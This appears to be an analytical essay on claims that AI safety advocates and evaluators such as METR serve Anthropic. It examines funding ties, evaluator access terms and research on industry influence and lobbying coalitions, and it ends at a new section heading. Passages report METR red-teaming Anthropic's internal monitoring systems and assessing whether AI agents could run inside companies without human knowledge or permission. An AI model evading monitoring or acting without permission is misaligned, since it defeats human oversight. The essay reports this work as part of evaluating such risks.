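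Sacks suggested that Coxon might have joined Anthropic planning to leave in this way. Coxon had worked there for only a few months, and in 2022 he had received a scholarship of roughly $20,000 from a Good Ventures programme. Coxon told the television host Bret Baier that he had worked with no one. Amuse on X, though hostile to Anthropic, calls Sacks's suggestion an allegation and concedes that the scholarship is consistent with either account.

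Some of this is good evidence of planning. A newspaper can't report a resignation before it is public unless someone has told the paper, and a publicity firm doesn't usually find a client overnight. But people who expect to make news often brief a reporter in advance. Wilcox doesn't say who hired DEY, which would matter most. Calvin, Wildeford and Kokotajlo, who posted early, work on AI policy full time. They may have known what was coming, or they may just have been quick to share something that supported their case.

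Even a fully planned campaign wouldn't show that Anthropic was behind it. Coxon accused the company of endangering everyone's lives weeks before it hoped to sell shares to the public. Erickson himself relays a CNBC report that the filing would list a backlash against AI as a risk to the business. Accusers reply that fear helps Anthropic get rules that burden its rivals. They note that Dario Amodei published his call for embedded evaluators and a coordinated slowdown four days after the resignation, but that timing is consistent with the company either planning the episode or being embarrassed by it. The critics produced no evidence of a payment, message or instruction from Anthropic.

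They also emphasized that Anthropic employees had backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, endorsed the warning 83 minutes after the thread appeared and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Amuse on X argues that this starts to look like a company estimate. But *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. A company running a publicity campaign is unlikely to want its head of alignment science to say that. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya offers a simpler explanation, which Amuse on X considers probably correct: management can't disavow Hubinger because many people at Anthropic believe the same thing.

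The size of the audience is the strangest part. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg suggests that public opinion had since changed. By September 2026, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building data centres quickly was not a good thing, and politicians of both parties had begun to restrict them. He also describes an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A few early posts from well-known accounts can start one, whether or not the belief is true.

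So the advocacy network may well have helped spread Coxon's thread, as Sacks claimed. Erickson also reports that 76% of the 3,500 reposting accounts Thayer sampled were foreign. We can't tell whether that is unusual without knowing what share of the accounts reposting other popular AI threads are foreign.

A more substantial complaint about Coxon is that he offered a forecast about competition and no evidence of misconduct. When WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he replied, "No, not yet." Reporters who treated his resignation as a disclosure therefore overstated it. The lack of evidence is a reason to give his warning less weight, but it doesn't indicate whom he was working for.

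### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

Sacks's remark about METR's ties to Anthropic is partly true. METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, which former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano led. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and its staff include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

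The claim about investors is weaker. Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, alleged in September 2026 that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund METR through Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos reported his claim without checking it. Moskovitz and the two organisations don't appear on METR's list of supporters, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, which can pass on money from donors METR doesn't name.

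The list does include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so METR has a documented link to Tallinn. The fund's whole 2025 recommendation of $548,000 is less than 1% of the $71 million in commitments that METR raised over six months in 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes an early gift of about $17 million through that project, a funding initiative hosted by the conference organiser TED.

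METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations given or directed by employees of frontier companies. Its rule was looser when Barnes wrote in *Quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and that such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". The stricter rule matters more now that many Anthropic employees own valuable shares, because they could otherwise become METR's main donors.

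Apollo Research also evaluates AI models, but its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that evaluators should be paid and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Companies pay their own financial auditors, for example, but those auditors must also follow legal rules on independence. No comparable rules bind AI evaluators, so METR's refusal of company money partly takes the place of such rules.

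METR depends on AI companies more for access than for money. Companies give it "significant free tokens", or free use of their models. METR could probably buy ordinary use with its $71 million in new commitments, but companies don't sell access to unreleased models or internal records. If Anthropic withdrew that access, METR's reports would lose much of their value.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, bases his case against METR largely on this problem. He argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He also thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors, which treat close personal relationships as conflicts of interest. He is probably right about that. But financial auditing is a large profession, whereas few people outside the AI companies and their social circles have the skills to test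 frontier models. A strict rule would exclude many of the people who can do the work.

A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. It kept customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had since become more open in the talks.

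These terms are better than a veto, but Anthropic still wrote them and chose its evaluator. The criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) bar evaluators from holding equity in the company they evaluate, but don't stop a donor with equity from funding the evaluator. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that also reviews Anthropic's work, has weaker protection than METR because for now it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. In 2025, Tallinn's fund recommended a larger grant for SecureBio than for METR.

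METR has published work that one would not expect from a front group. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it published an account of a similar exercise at OpenAI. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, when METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report that autumn, it questioned the methods but agreed that the risk was low. Either a captured or an honest evaluator might have reached that verdict, so the best check would be for an evaluator with no ties to repeat the review with the same access.

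### Opposition and silence

Several groups that Tallinn funds, or people at those groups, have publicly criticised Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, which published the November statement against Anthropic, is on his fund's 2025 list, and so is MIRI, whose leading figures signed the statement. Tallinn is also a founder of the Future of Life Institute, another signatory's organisation. Encode's general counsel criticised Anthropic's draft bill.

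The groups' attacks on Anthropic are fairly strong evidence that Tallinn's money doesn't buy loyalty to the company. Dismissing the attacks as a performance would mean that nothing the groups did could count as evidence of independence. The attacks are weaker evidence that the groups are independent of Tallinn himself, because he may agree with their criticism. Testing that would require an issue on which they oppose him. It would also help to see whether, in his next round of grants, he punishes the groups that signed.

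In a friendly reply, Amodei thanked Calvin for his "investigative work" and wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day. It is easy for him to be gracious, since Encode, unlike an evaluator inside the company's offices, doesn't need Anthropic's permission to do its work.

If self-censorship is a problem, it is therefore more likely among evaluators than among campaigners, and METR has described some self-censorship of its own. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the public report. But each company could withdraw silently until it had approved the release of its non-public information, so one that disliked what METR was finding could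 have left without the public learning that it had taken part.

METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with the companies had affected the design of the exercise and some smaller decisions. It rarely pushed back on redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims. A reader commented that METR left these claims out to preserve its relationships, but METR says they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It stands by its conclusions.

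Careful researchers drop claims they can't defend, so some of these omissions may have been ordinary editing. The worry is that METR asked for stronger proof of claims that would embarrass a company than of claims that would please one. An outsider can't see that in a finished report, and METR's staff might not notice it themselves. METR also wrote a private report for each company before the public one. Comparing the private reports with the public one would show what was left out and which companies benefited, but only METR has all the private reports.

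## What do studies find about industry influence on AI policy?

Most research on industry influence covers companies and officials rather than the advocates whom critics accuse of serving AI developers. It is still relevant to the accusation because it indicates what the companies want from the law. If they mostly fight regulation, a group that campaigns for strict rules is less likely to be serving them.

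In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. They asked what regulatory capture would look like, who in the industry was influencing policy, and how. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to weak AI regulation or none, the opposite of what Sacks and Andreessen allege. They also worried about rules that overemphasize some policy goals, which could include the complaint that concern about extinction risk crowds out concern about discrimination and surveillance.

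Fifteen of the 17 experts interviewed named agenda-setting, which means influence over which problems officials take up. Thirteen named advocacy, and ten named academic capture, in which industry money and resources shape research. Nine named information management, or control over what officials learn. Seven named media capture, and seven named a form of cultural capture in which officials defer to people whose status impresses them.

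These counts measure how many experts believe companies exert influence through a channel, not how much they exert. An expert may have seen companies set the agenda or only read that they do. People who worry about capture may also be more willing to be interviewed about it. Agenda-setting, the channel the experts named most often, is especially hard to trace to a company. If a senator holds a hearing on AI and biological weapons, the idea may have come from Anthropic, a safety group or the senator's own reading.

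### Tactics in the news

The AI Accountability Lab tried to count instances of influence instead of asking about them. Seven researchers met weekly for more than ten months and drew up a list of 27 tactics in five categories. The tactics include bribery, private meetings and "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of safety without doing much about it. The researchers found 249 instances of these tactics in 100 news articles.

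Each of the 249 instances is a news report of a tactic, not a law or agency that industry captured. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or whether the tactics changed any regulation.

The total also depends heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. The AI Accountability Lab's summary describes all 100 as coming from the periods around four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. According to the paper, only 75 did, all of them from Reuters. The other 25 were drawn at random from 100 articles that the researchers had shared among themselves and had picked because they dealt with capture. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those 25 but only 3% of the Reuters articles, and the revolving door between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively.

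The Reuters articles are also unrepresentative of ordinary coverage. During a summit or a final negotiation, companies make announcements, executives meet ministers, and politicians promise growth, so reporters have more tactics to write about. The researchers also kept only articles whose headlines included words such as "OpenAI", "Musk", "antitrust" or "regulation". Of the 75 articles, 64 contained at least one tactic, but that proportion would probably be lower in a quiet month.

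The choice of events also leaves out some of the most relevant fights. The three search periods ran from October 2023 to February 2024, from April to June 2024, and from January to March 2025. Safety groups and companies argued intensely over California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety precautions from developers of the largest models. The legislature passed it in August 2024 and the governor vetoed it in September, so the final weeks of the argument fall between the second and third periods. The average number of tactics per article rose from about two in the first two periods to about three in the last. Companies may have become bolder, or the Paris summit may have been more about investment.

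Two researchers labelled each of the 100 articles separately. They chose exactly the same tactics for 21 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. This is a reasonable method, but another team could arrive at a very different total.

Some disagreement was probably unavoidable, because several labels require a judgement about sincerity or evidence. A company that plays down a danger can be labelled "undermining risks". One that warns of a danger can be labelled "hyping technologies" or "ethics washing" if the reader finds the warning unsupported or the company's conduct insincere. Because both warnings and reassurances can count as capture, the scheme is poorly suited to judging whether Anthropic means what it says.

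The researchers found arguments accompanying these tactics in 49 articles and grouped them into 11 kinds. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). None of the 11 is a demand for stricter law in the name of safety. The closest is a preference for self-regulation, where companies accept that rules are necessary but want to write non-binding ones themselves. Like Wei's experts, the news coverage mostly points to an industry that resists rules.

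The lab discloses grants from the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative, among others, but the count has the same problems regardless of who funded it.

### What companies write to the government

When a federal agency considers a rule on AI or wants information about it, it opens a docket, a public file to which anyone can submit a comment. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that well-resourced participants can gain an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical information, which she calls information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 dockets. The study used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and compared six types of commenter.

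Businesses cite less research in their comments than most other groups do, which suggests that they are not overwhelming officials with it. A business comment of typical length contains about four citations, while a university comment of the same length contains nearly ten. The table gives each group's citation rate relative to that of businesses, for comments of equal length.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles |
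|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Governments | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 |

Trade associations cite legal sources about three times as often as businesses do, so companies may be leaving legal arguments to the associations that represent them. But the associations don't cite significantly more research than businesses, so even counted together, the two would still cite far less research than universities.

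Tran and colleagues also found that businesses did not cite their own work more than others did, though they had expected this because an earlier study had found it in public health. Self-citation was common across all types of organisation, but 38 organisations accounted for 55% of it. Thirteen of these were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, and the rest were universities and trade associations. An agency that wants to avoid hearing one organisation's research repeatedly should therefore watch particular organisations, including some non-profits.

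Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments *alone* are a means to information capture. They limit the claim to comments because companies have other routes, such as lobbyists, hearings and the press.

Even for comments, the test is narrow. Citations capture published knowledge, but an AI company's main advantage is what it knows about its own models and hasn't published. A developer that tells an agency what its next model can do has nothing to cite. Tran and colleagues also excluded supplementary attachments such as reports and research papers, where a company trying to overwhelm officials would put most of its material. This exclusion probably matters little, since only 165 submissions had more than one attachment.

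More importantly, they couldn't measure what agencies did with the comments, because many of the dockets haven't led to a rule. The research they review on other subjects is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that roughly two-thirds of an agency's references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups and then rejected their requests.

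Tran and colleagues' evidence doesn't show that civil society commenters are "honest brokers", meaning that they widen the choices open to officials. Tran and colleagues use the label because these commenters cite many kinds of sources, but a campaign group can cite court cases, scientific papers and government reports that all favour one policy. The study didn't examine how commenters used their sources, and its citation counts would look much the same whether safety groups were honest brokers or campaigners for a single policy.

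In early 2025 the White House asked what should go into its AI Action Plan, and it later published 10,068 responses. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) studied these in *The People Have Spoken* to find out what commenters wanted, which citations don't show. They read 45 responses closely and used a language model to sort the full set by type of institution and by outlook, after discarding 485 that lacked useful policy input. The six outlooks included "safety advocate", for comments that prioritized long-term and catastrophic risks, and "accelerationist", for comments that stressed speed and deregulation.

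Frontier developers, internet platforms and venture capital firms tended to be accelerationists. Older suppliers of business technology more often presented themselves as responsible AI advocates. Safety advocacy was largely absent from the industry, though Anthropic was a notable exception.

This counts against Andreessen's cartel theory, since most of the supposed members asked for light regulation. It fits Sacks's narrower charge against Anthropic better, but it fits equally well if Anthropic just disagrees with its competitors about the danger. The companies may also have tailored their responses to their audience. The request followed an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, so a company that privately wanted strict rules had little reason to ask for them then.

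The sorting has weaknesses too. Two language models agreed on the outlook of about 85% of the comments on which Carvão and colleagues compared them, but both could be wrong even when they agree. The "civil society" group also includes individuals, trade associations and large companies outside technology, such as PepsiCo and JPMorgan Chase, so the contrast between industry and civil society is less clear than it sounds. People chose whether to write in, so the responses may not be the representative snapshot of American opinion that Carvão and colleagues describe. Harvard published the study as a working paper without formal review.

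### Hearings and lobbyists

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Senate committees choose their witnesses, and Leach found that the 21 people who testified, for a total of 15 hours, overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. In her account, participants used stories about technology to argue for some kinds of regulation and cast the alternatives as anything from infeasible to anti-American.

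These hearings are a plausible example of the agenda-setting that Wei's experts described. The senators may have picked up their sense of what is possible from people who would be subject to the resulting rules. A close reading of testimony can't show that they did, because the senators may already have held those views and invited witnesses who shared them. Six hearings by one subcommittee are also a small part of what Congress did on AI in those years.

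A witness's industry background is also an uncertain guide to their loyalties. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who had become a critic of the company, testified at the last of the six hearings, on "Insiders' Perspectives". Counting witnesses with industry backgrounds would therefore overstate the companies' support among witnesses.

The number of companies lobbying on AI more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, according to a figure cited in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025). The figure doesn't measure how much the companies spent, and many of them presumably use AI rather than build it.

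Official disclosures don't show how much companies spend on AI policy either. Organisations that lobby the federal government file quarterly reports with a single spending total and a list of issues. Google's total therefore mixes AI with antitrust, privacy and tax, while nearly all of Anthropic's concerns AI. Comparing the two totals would be misleading, and adding up the totals of every company that mentions AI would greatly overstate spending on AI policy. Companies name bills in these reports but don't have to disclose which side they took, so a rise in lobbying could mean that they are seeking rules that hurt their rivals or that they are trying to stop rules altogether. AI companies and their investors have also begun spending on elections, which is disclosed in separate filings.

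### Can talk of safety serve the companies?

Two academic arguments come closer to the accusation, because they concern safety regulation and safety research rather than industry influence in general.

According to Dickinson's summary, Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Dickinson adds that lawmakers who rush to protect people from a new technology may expose them to regulatory capture, a danger that is harder to see and lasts longer.

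This could happen with a safety law. If Congress required tests for dangerous capabilities, someone would have to decide which capabilities are dangerous, how to test for them and what counts as passing. The people best able to answer often work for the companies, and by the time an agency has learned enough to disagree, the models have changed. The agency might adopt the tests that the largest companies already run, and the advocates who asked for the law might be the most disappointed by it.

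*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a partial reply, although it opposes a central government regulator. It points out that technology companies in recent decades have very rarely lobbied for regulation that shuts out competitors, and have more often turned existing regulatory structures to their advantage. It also argues that an AI regulator could end up serving AI's opponents, because many other groups could try to sway it, including doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies whose work AI threatens.

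The historical point is useful but may not apply today, because Google and Meta grew up in markets with little regulation, whereas the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have openly asked for some. A better reply to Metcalf is that his three conditions would give companies power whether or not Congress passes a safety law. Companies that know more than officials and have more money can also use those advantages to block or weaken a law, which is what Wei's experts mostly feared. The conditions are therefore a reason to build expertise in government and fund independent research, as Wei and colleagues recommend. They would be a reason to drop safety regulation only if they led to what Moss and Carpenter call strong capture, in which a law is worse than none.

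Yew and Judge argue that some safety techniques can help AI companies avoid laws that don't exist yet, by steering governments towards voluntary standards that the companies control. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who observed in 2003 that software can be a way around the law. File-sharing networks, for example, were designed to avoid copyright.

Their best example is evaluations, the tests companies use to check whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Companies present these tests as rigorous enough to support a voluntary promise to add certain protections if a model reaches a certain level of danger. But when legislators propose a binding law, companies describe the same science as immature. In a 2024 letter on SB 1047, Amodei wrote that its "nascency" was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had used the same word in 2023 when it urged the government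 to help mature evaluation methods. Governments and universities then work on improving the tests, which lends authority to the voluntary promises while legislation is delayed.

Yew and Judge compare this with the credit rating agencies that banks paid to rate their bonds. They note that Britain's AI Safety Institute often doesn't disclose its test results or whether companies acted on them, so the public may take comfort from tests it can't check.

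Yew and Judge also include open-source releases among the practices that companies use to shape the law. Google told the EU in 2021 that open-source software should fall outside the AI Act, and the final law included an exemption. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047. Appeals to openness can serve Meta in the same way that appeals to safety may serve Anthropic, and LeCun's complaint about regulatory capture came from the open-source side.

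Yew and Judge don't deny that the techniques can protect people. A test can find a real danger and also help a company delay a law. This makes their argument more reasonable but harder to check, because nearly any useful safety work by a company would fit it.

The strongest reply is that a binding law needs the same tests. A legislature can't sensibly require developers to test for dangerous capabilities until somebody knows how, so early work on evaluations may help make regulation possible rather than replace it. Anthropic's later conduct gives this some support. It called the science immature in 2024, but it backed California's transparency law in 2025, and in July 2026 Amodei asked for mandatory testing of highly capable models. A company that only wanted delay could have kept calling the science immature. Yew and Judge could answer that mandatory testing suits a company that helped design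 the tests. This objection would be strong if the law also let companies choose their evaluators or decide what counts as passing, as Stosz fears.

The argument is also about what companies do, and it doesn't easily apply to advocates. In 2024, while Amodei was urging California not to be too prescriptive, the Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode drew the opposite conclusion from much the same science and were sponsoring the bill he wanted to soften.

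AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* extends the criticism beyond the companies. It argues that broad interest in existential risk among philanthropists and governments strengthened the government's ties to industry, because most of the resulting efforts were voluntary and led by industry. One of its examples is Scale AI, which worked with the American AI Safety Institute on evaluating models.

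That claim needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Congress had failed for years to pass a general privacy law, which has little to do with existential risk, so binding AI rules might not have passed even if nobody had talked about extinction. Voluntary schemes may have been all that remained after the companies and their allies had defeated stronger ones. A fair test would be whether safety groups accepted voluntary schemes in place of laws or kept asking for laws as well.

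### Where safety advocates appear in the data

Carvão and colleagues come closest to separating safety advocates from companies, because they recorded a commenter's outlook and type of institution separately. This let them see that Anthropic wrote like a safety advocate while most of its competitors did not. But they based the outlook label on the text of the comment, not on who funds the writer. A group that depends on money from Anthropic's investors and a group with no ties to them would get the same label if they wrote the same thing.

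Tran and colleagues separate companies from civil society organisations but have no category for safety groups. The Center for AI Safety would be grouped with digital rights groups that distrust it, and averaging would hide any difference between them. Because the commenters' names are known, it would be fairly easy to sort the organisations by cause and funding, then check whether groups with ties to Anthropic's investors ask for softer rules than similar groups without such ties.

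The AI Accountability Lab's scheme is designed to identify company tactics and government complicity. It has no category for an independent group that wants a strict law for its own reasons. Wei and colleagues likewise asked their experts about industry influence. Neither result shows whether a particular safety group is captured, although critics could easily quote either as if it did.

None of these studies measures the effect of the capture accusation. Most of their material also predates the main attacks in October 2025, when Sacks accused Anthropic and Krishnan turned on the safety groups. This earlier material includes the Senate hearings, the interviews, the Reuters articles and the Action Plan comments.

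Measuring the effect would require dated records of who worked with whom. A researcher could take groups that signed letters together before October 2025 and check whether those that critics later named lost more co-signers than similar groups that nobody named. Public comments contain some of this information, because organisations often submit them jointly. Their lists of signatories would be a good place to start. Tran and colleagues removed these lists before counting words, which was sensible for a study of citations.

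## When do companies and public-interest groups lobby together successfully?

When a company and a campaign group sign the same letter, the company risks having to accept a stricter rule than it wanted, and the group risks being accused of working for the company. Political scientists have studied why organisations form such alliances and when they get what they asked for. The research covers subjects such as welfare, banking and the environment, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

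### Alliances built on beliefs

Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework in the early 1980s to explain policy conflicts that last many years. They looked at everyone who regularly works on a problem such as air pollution, including officials, researchers and lobbyists, and sorted their beliefs into three layers. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how far to trust markets or governments. Policy core beliefs apply those values to the problem, and include views on how serious it is, what causes it and who should have the power to deal with it. Secondary beliefs are about particular measures, such as the size of a fine or the revenue threshold in a bill.

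In this framework, lasting alliances form around policy core beliefs. People rarely give up these beliefs and tend to interpret new evidence in ways that protect them. They change their minds about particular measures much more easily, sometimes because of one study or a better offer in a negotiation. An alliance based only on support for one measure can therefore lose its purpose when that measure is amended, and the partners may want opposite things from the next bill.

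Suppose Anthropic, a safety group and a digital rights group all support a bill that makes developers publish their safety tests. Anthropic and the safety group both think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The digital rights group doubts this and supports the bill because it distrusts large companies. It looks like the partner most likely to leave, but Anthropic and the safety group could split too, because who should hold power is also a policy core question. If the safety group wants a public regulator that can block a model and Anthropic prefers private auditors, they have a major disagreement that their shared fear may not outweigh.

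Researchers disagree about whether coalitions need shared core beliefs. AI policy may also be too young for the framework to fit well. Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues, in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, distinguish mature policy fields from new ones, which can form when a disruptive technology reaches the public agenda. In a new field, many people haven't yet worked out what they think. Some early AI alliances may have joined people who did not yet know what they disagreed about.

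### Alliances built on resources

Other research looks at what each partner gains. A company can bring money, lobbyists and technical knowledge, while a campaign group can bring members, public trust and access to legislators who wouldn't take the company's word. Early studies mostly treated coalitions as a way to pool such resources that required some compromise, according to Dodyk's (2024) literature review in *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions*. Labanino lists other influences that researchers have found, including a group's sense of identity and its fears for its own survival.

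On this view, the partners need to agree only on the demand itself, like Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, and the alliance lasts as long as each does better inside it than outside. Who else has joined also matters. Heaney and Leifeld, in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, argue that groups may contribute more to a bipartisan coalition if they see its breadth as a sign that it will win.

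Matt Grossmann and Casey Dominguez found that American interest groups form two party camps when they endorse and fund candidates, but make more varied alliances over legislation (reported in *Interest Groups and Strange Bedfellows*, The Monkey Cage, 2009). These varied alliances may be becoming less common. In the podcast *Counterproductive interest group polarization* (Grossmann, 2025), the political scientist Jesse Crosson describes groups that increasingly take positions outside their expertise to support their party's side. They could lose the broader coalitions they need to pass laws as a result.

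Alliances can also depend on both belief and self-interest. In a study of German munitions policy, Pechmann and Hinkel add "material beliefs" to the advocacy coalition framework to account for self-interest (*Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy*, Policy & Politics, 2026). They found that opposing sides may start to collaborate without striking a bargain, because old coalitions dissolve, new actors arrive and beliefs move closer together. To judge whether an alliance with Anthropic will last, a researcher therefore has to follow both the company's beliefs and its commercial interests, since either could change.

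### Do mixed coalitions win more often?

According to Dodyk, the first studies found that lobbying in a coalition had either no relationship with success or a negative one. Later work found that a mixed membership often helps coalitions succeed.

*When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) examined 122 coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Coalitions that combined different kinds of interest, such as business associations and non-governmental organisations, got what they wanted significantly more often than uniform ones on issues that attracted many lobbyists, but did worse on issues that attracted few.

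Junk's explanation is that politicians worry about a backlash if they act on a crowded issue without broad support. Competition also gives the partners a reason to overcome their differences and work efficiently. When few people are watching, politicians have less need of a broad alliance, but its members still have to negotiate with each other and explain themselves to their supporters. A broad alliance would therefore suit a prominent AI bill, but probably not a technical standard that only a few specialists follow. A safety group might do better on such a standard by writing its own comment.

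Congressional committees in the United States ignore most of the bills they receive. Geoffrey Lorenz studied which ones they take up, using public records of which organisations supported or opposed more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. He explains in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* that committees tended to choose bills whose supporters came from many different industries and causes.

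Large coalitions tended to do worse than small ones, other things being equal. Campaign contributions from the interests on each side had no detectable association with whether a committee took up the bill. A coalition's diversity mattered more when different parties controlled the branches of government, because a bill then needed a wider range of support to become law.

Lorenz illustrates this with two Republican bills from 2017. The organisations opposing the repeal of Barack Obama's health care law were much more diverse than those supporting it, and the repeal failed. The other bill, which cut taxes, had more opponents than supporters among organisations, but its supporters were more diverse and it passed.

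These associations don't prove that diverse support causes success. A bill that already looks likely to pass may attract many kinds of supporters, and its sponsors may have removed whatever those supporters disliked. Lorenz also counts organisations as a coalition if they took the same public position, whether or not they worked together. If his result applies to AI, a safety group and a company could help a bill by endorsing it separately, and the group's critics would have fewer joint appearances to cite.

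Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, studied organisations that signed comments together on nearly 350 rules proposed by federal agencies between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different types of organisation, but they didn't favour coalitions that were bipartisan or dominated by business. Dodyk reports that Dwidar's later work found an advantage for partisan diversity too, so it is unclear how much bipartisanship helps. For a safety group, the more useful result may be that coalitions dominated by business had no advantage.

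Groups that lack money may have the most to gain from unlikely partners. *Strange Bedfellows* (Phinney, 2017) studies organisations that represented poor Americans in the years before the 1996 welfare reform. These organisations worked with diverse partners to combine different types of resources and send information to policymakers, and they chose their partners issue by issue.

During that period, for example, Republicans proposed a "family cap", which would have denied extra benefits to mothers who had another child while on welfare. Anti-poverty groups objected that it would hurt poor children, and opponents of abortion feared it would lead more women to end their pregnancies. The two groups could oppose the cap together without agreeing about abortion or welfare. Moderate senators removed it from the Senate bill in September 1995, though the wider reform still became law the next year.

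Phinney studied one policy change in detail, so the evidence is more useful for understanding how such alliances work than for estimating how often they succeed.

### What a legislator can learn from unlikely allies

A legislator learns more when an oil company and an environmental group both call an emissions rule workable than when two oil companies call it too expensive. Two oil companies would say that in any case, but a company and an environmental group that endorse a rule are holding back their usual complaints about cost and loopholes. Each has also given something up to reach a common position, which it would be less likely to do for a rule it thought worthless.

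*Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) proposes that busy legislators and their staff use a coalition's credibility as a shortcut instead of examining its claims. Lorenz thinks committee chairs also treat diverse support as an early sign that a bill can get through the rest of the legislative process, which is a separate question from whether it would make anyone safer.

Joint support is a weaker signal of a policy's merit when the partners' interests differ from each other's but both conflict with someone else's. A large AI developer and a safety group might agree on an approval process whose burden falls mainly on open-weight developers. Their agreement shows that the process suits both of them, but not whether it suits those who took no part in the negotiations.

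Partners can also use a coalition to hide information. Dodyk shows this with a mathematical model in which two groups can each investigate a policy and then show a policymaker what they found. They can withhold a finding but can't forge one. In Dodyk's example, a policy has a 25% chance of being good before anyone investigates. A favourable finding raises this to 60%, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 10%. These figures imply that two favourable findings raise the chance to about 87%, while one of each puts it at about 33%.

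Suppose a policymaker will adopt any policy that is at least 40% likely to be good. If the groups lobby separately, each promotes its own favourite policy. A group with a favourable finding shows it, and the policymaker adopts a policy that is 60% likely to be good. If the groups form a coalition behind a single policy, the second group can investigate after the first has found something unfavourable. If the second finding is favourable, they show only that one. The policymaker can't tell whether an unfavourable finding exists, because investigating takes resources and the groups may have stopped after one investigation. She can infer only that at least one of two possible investigations produced a favourable finding, so she judges the policy about 51% likely to be good. She still adopts it, even though in some cases she would have judged it 33% likely to be good if she had seen all the evidence.

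Now suppose her existing policy is better, so that she needs 70%. The coalition then has to produce two favourable findings instead of one, and she gains from evidence that neither group could have supplied alone. So the same two partners may inform or mislead her, depending on how hard she is to convince. Dodyk finds that groups hide information in this way when their interests differ moderately. If their interests differ too much, the compromise isn't worth making.

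This is a theory, and Dodyk points out that nobody has tested the usual assumption that coalitions pool what their members know. The theory suggests that, as a precaution, a legislator who receives a joint proposal from an AI company and a safety group could ask each separately for everything it knows about the proposal, including any tests that went badly.

### When the company pays its ally

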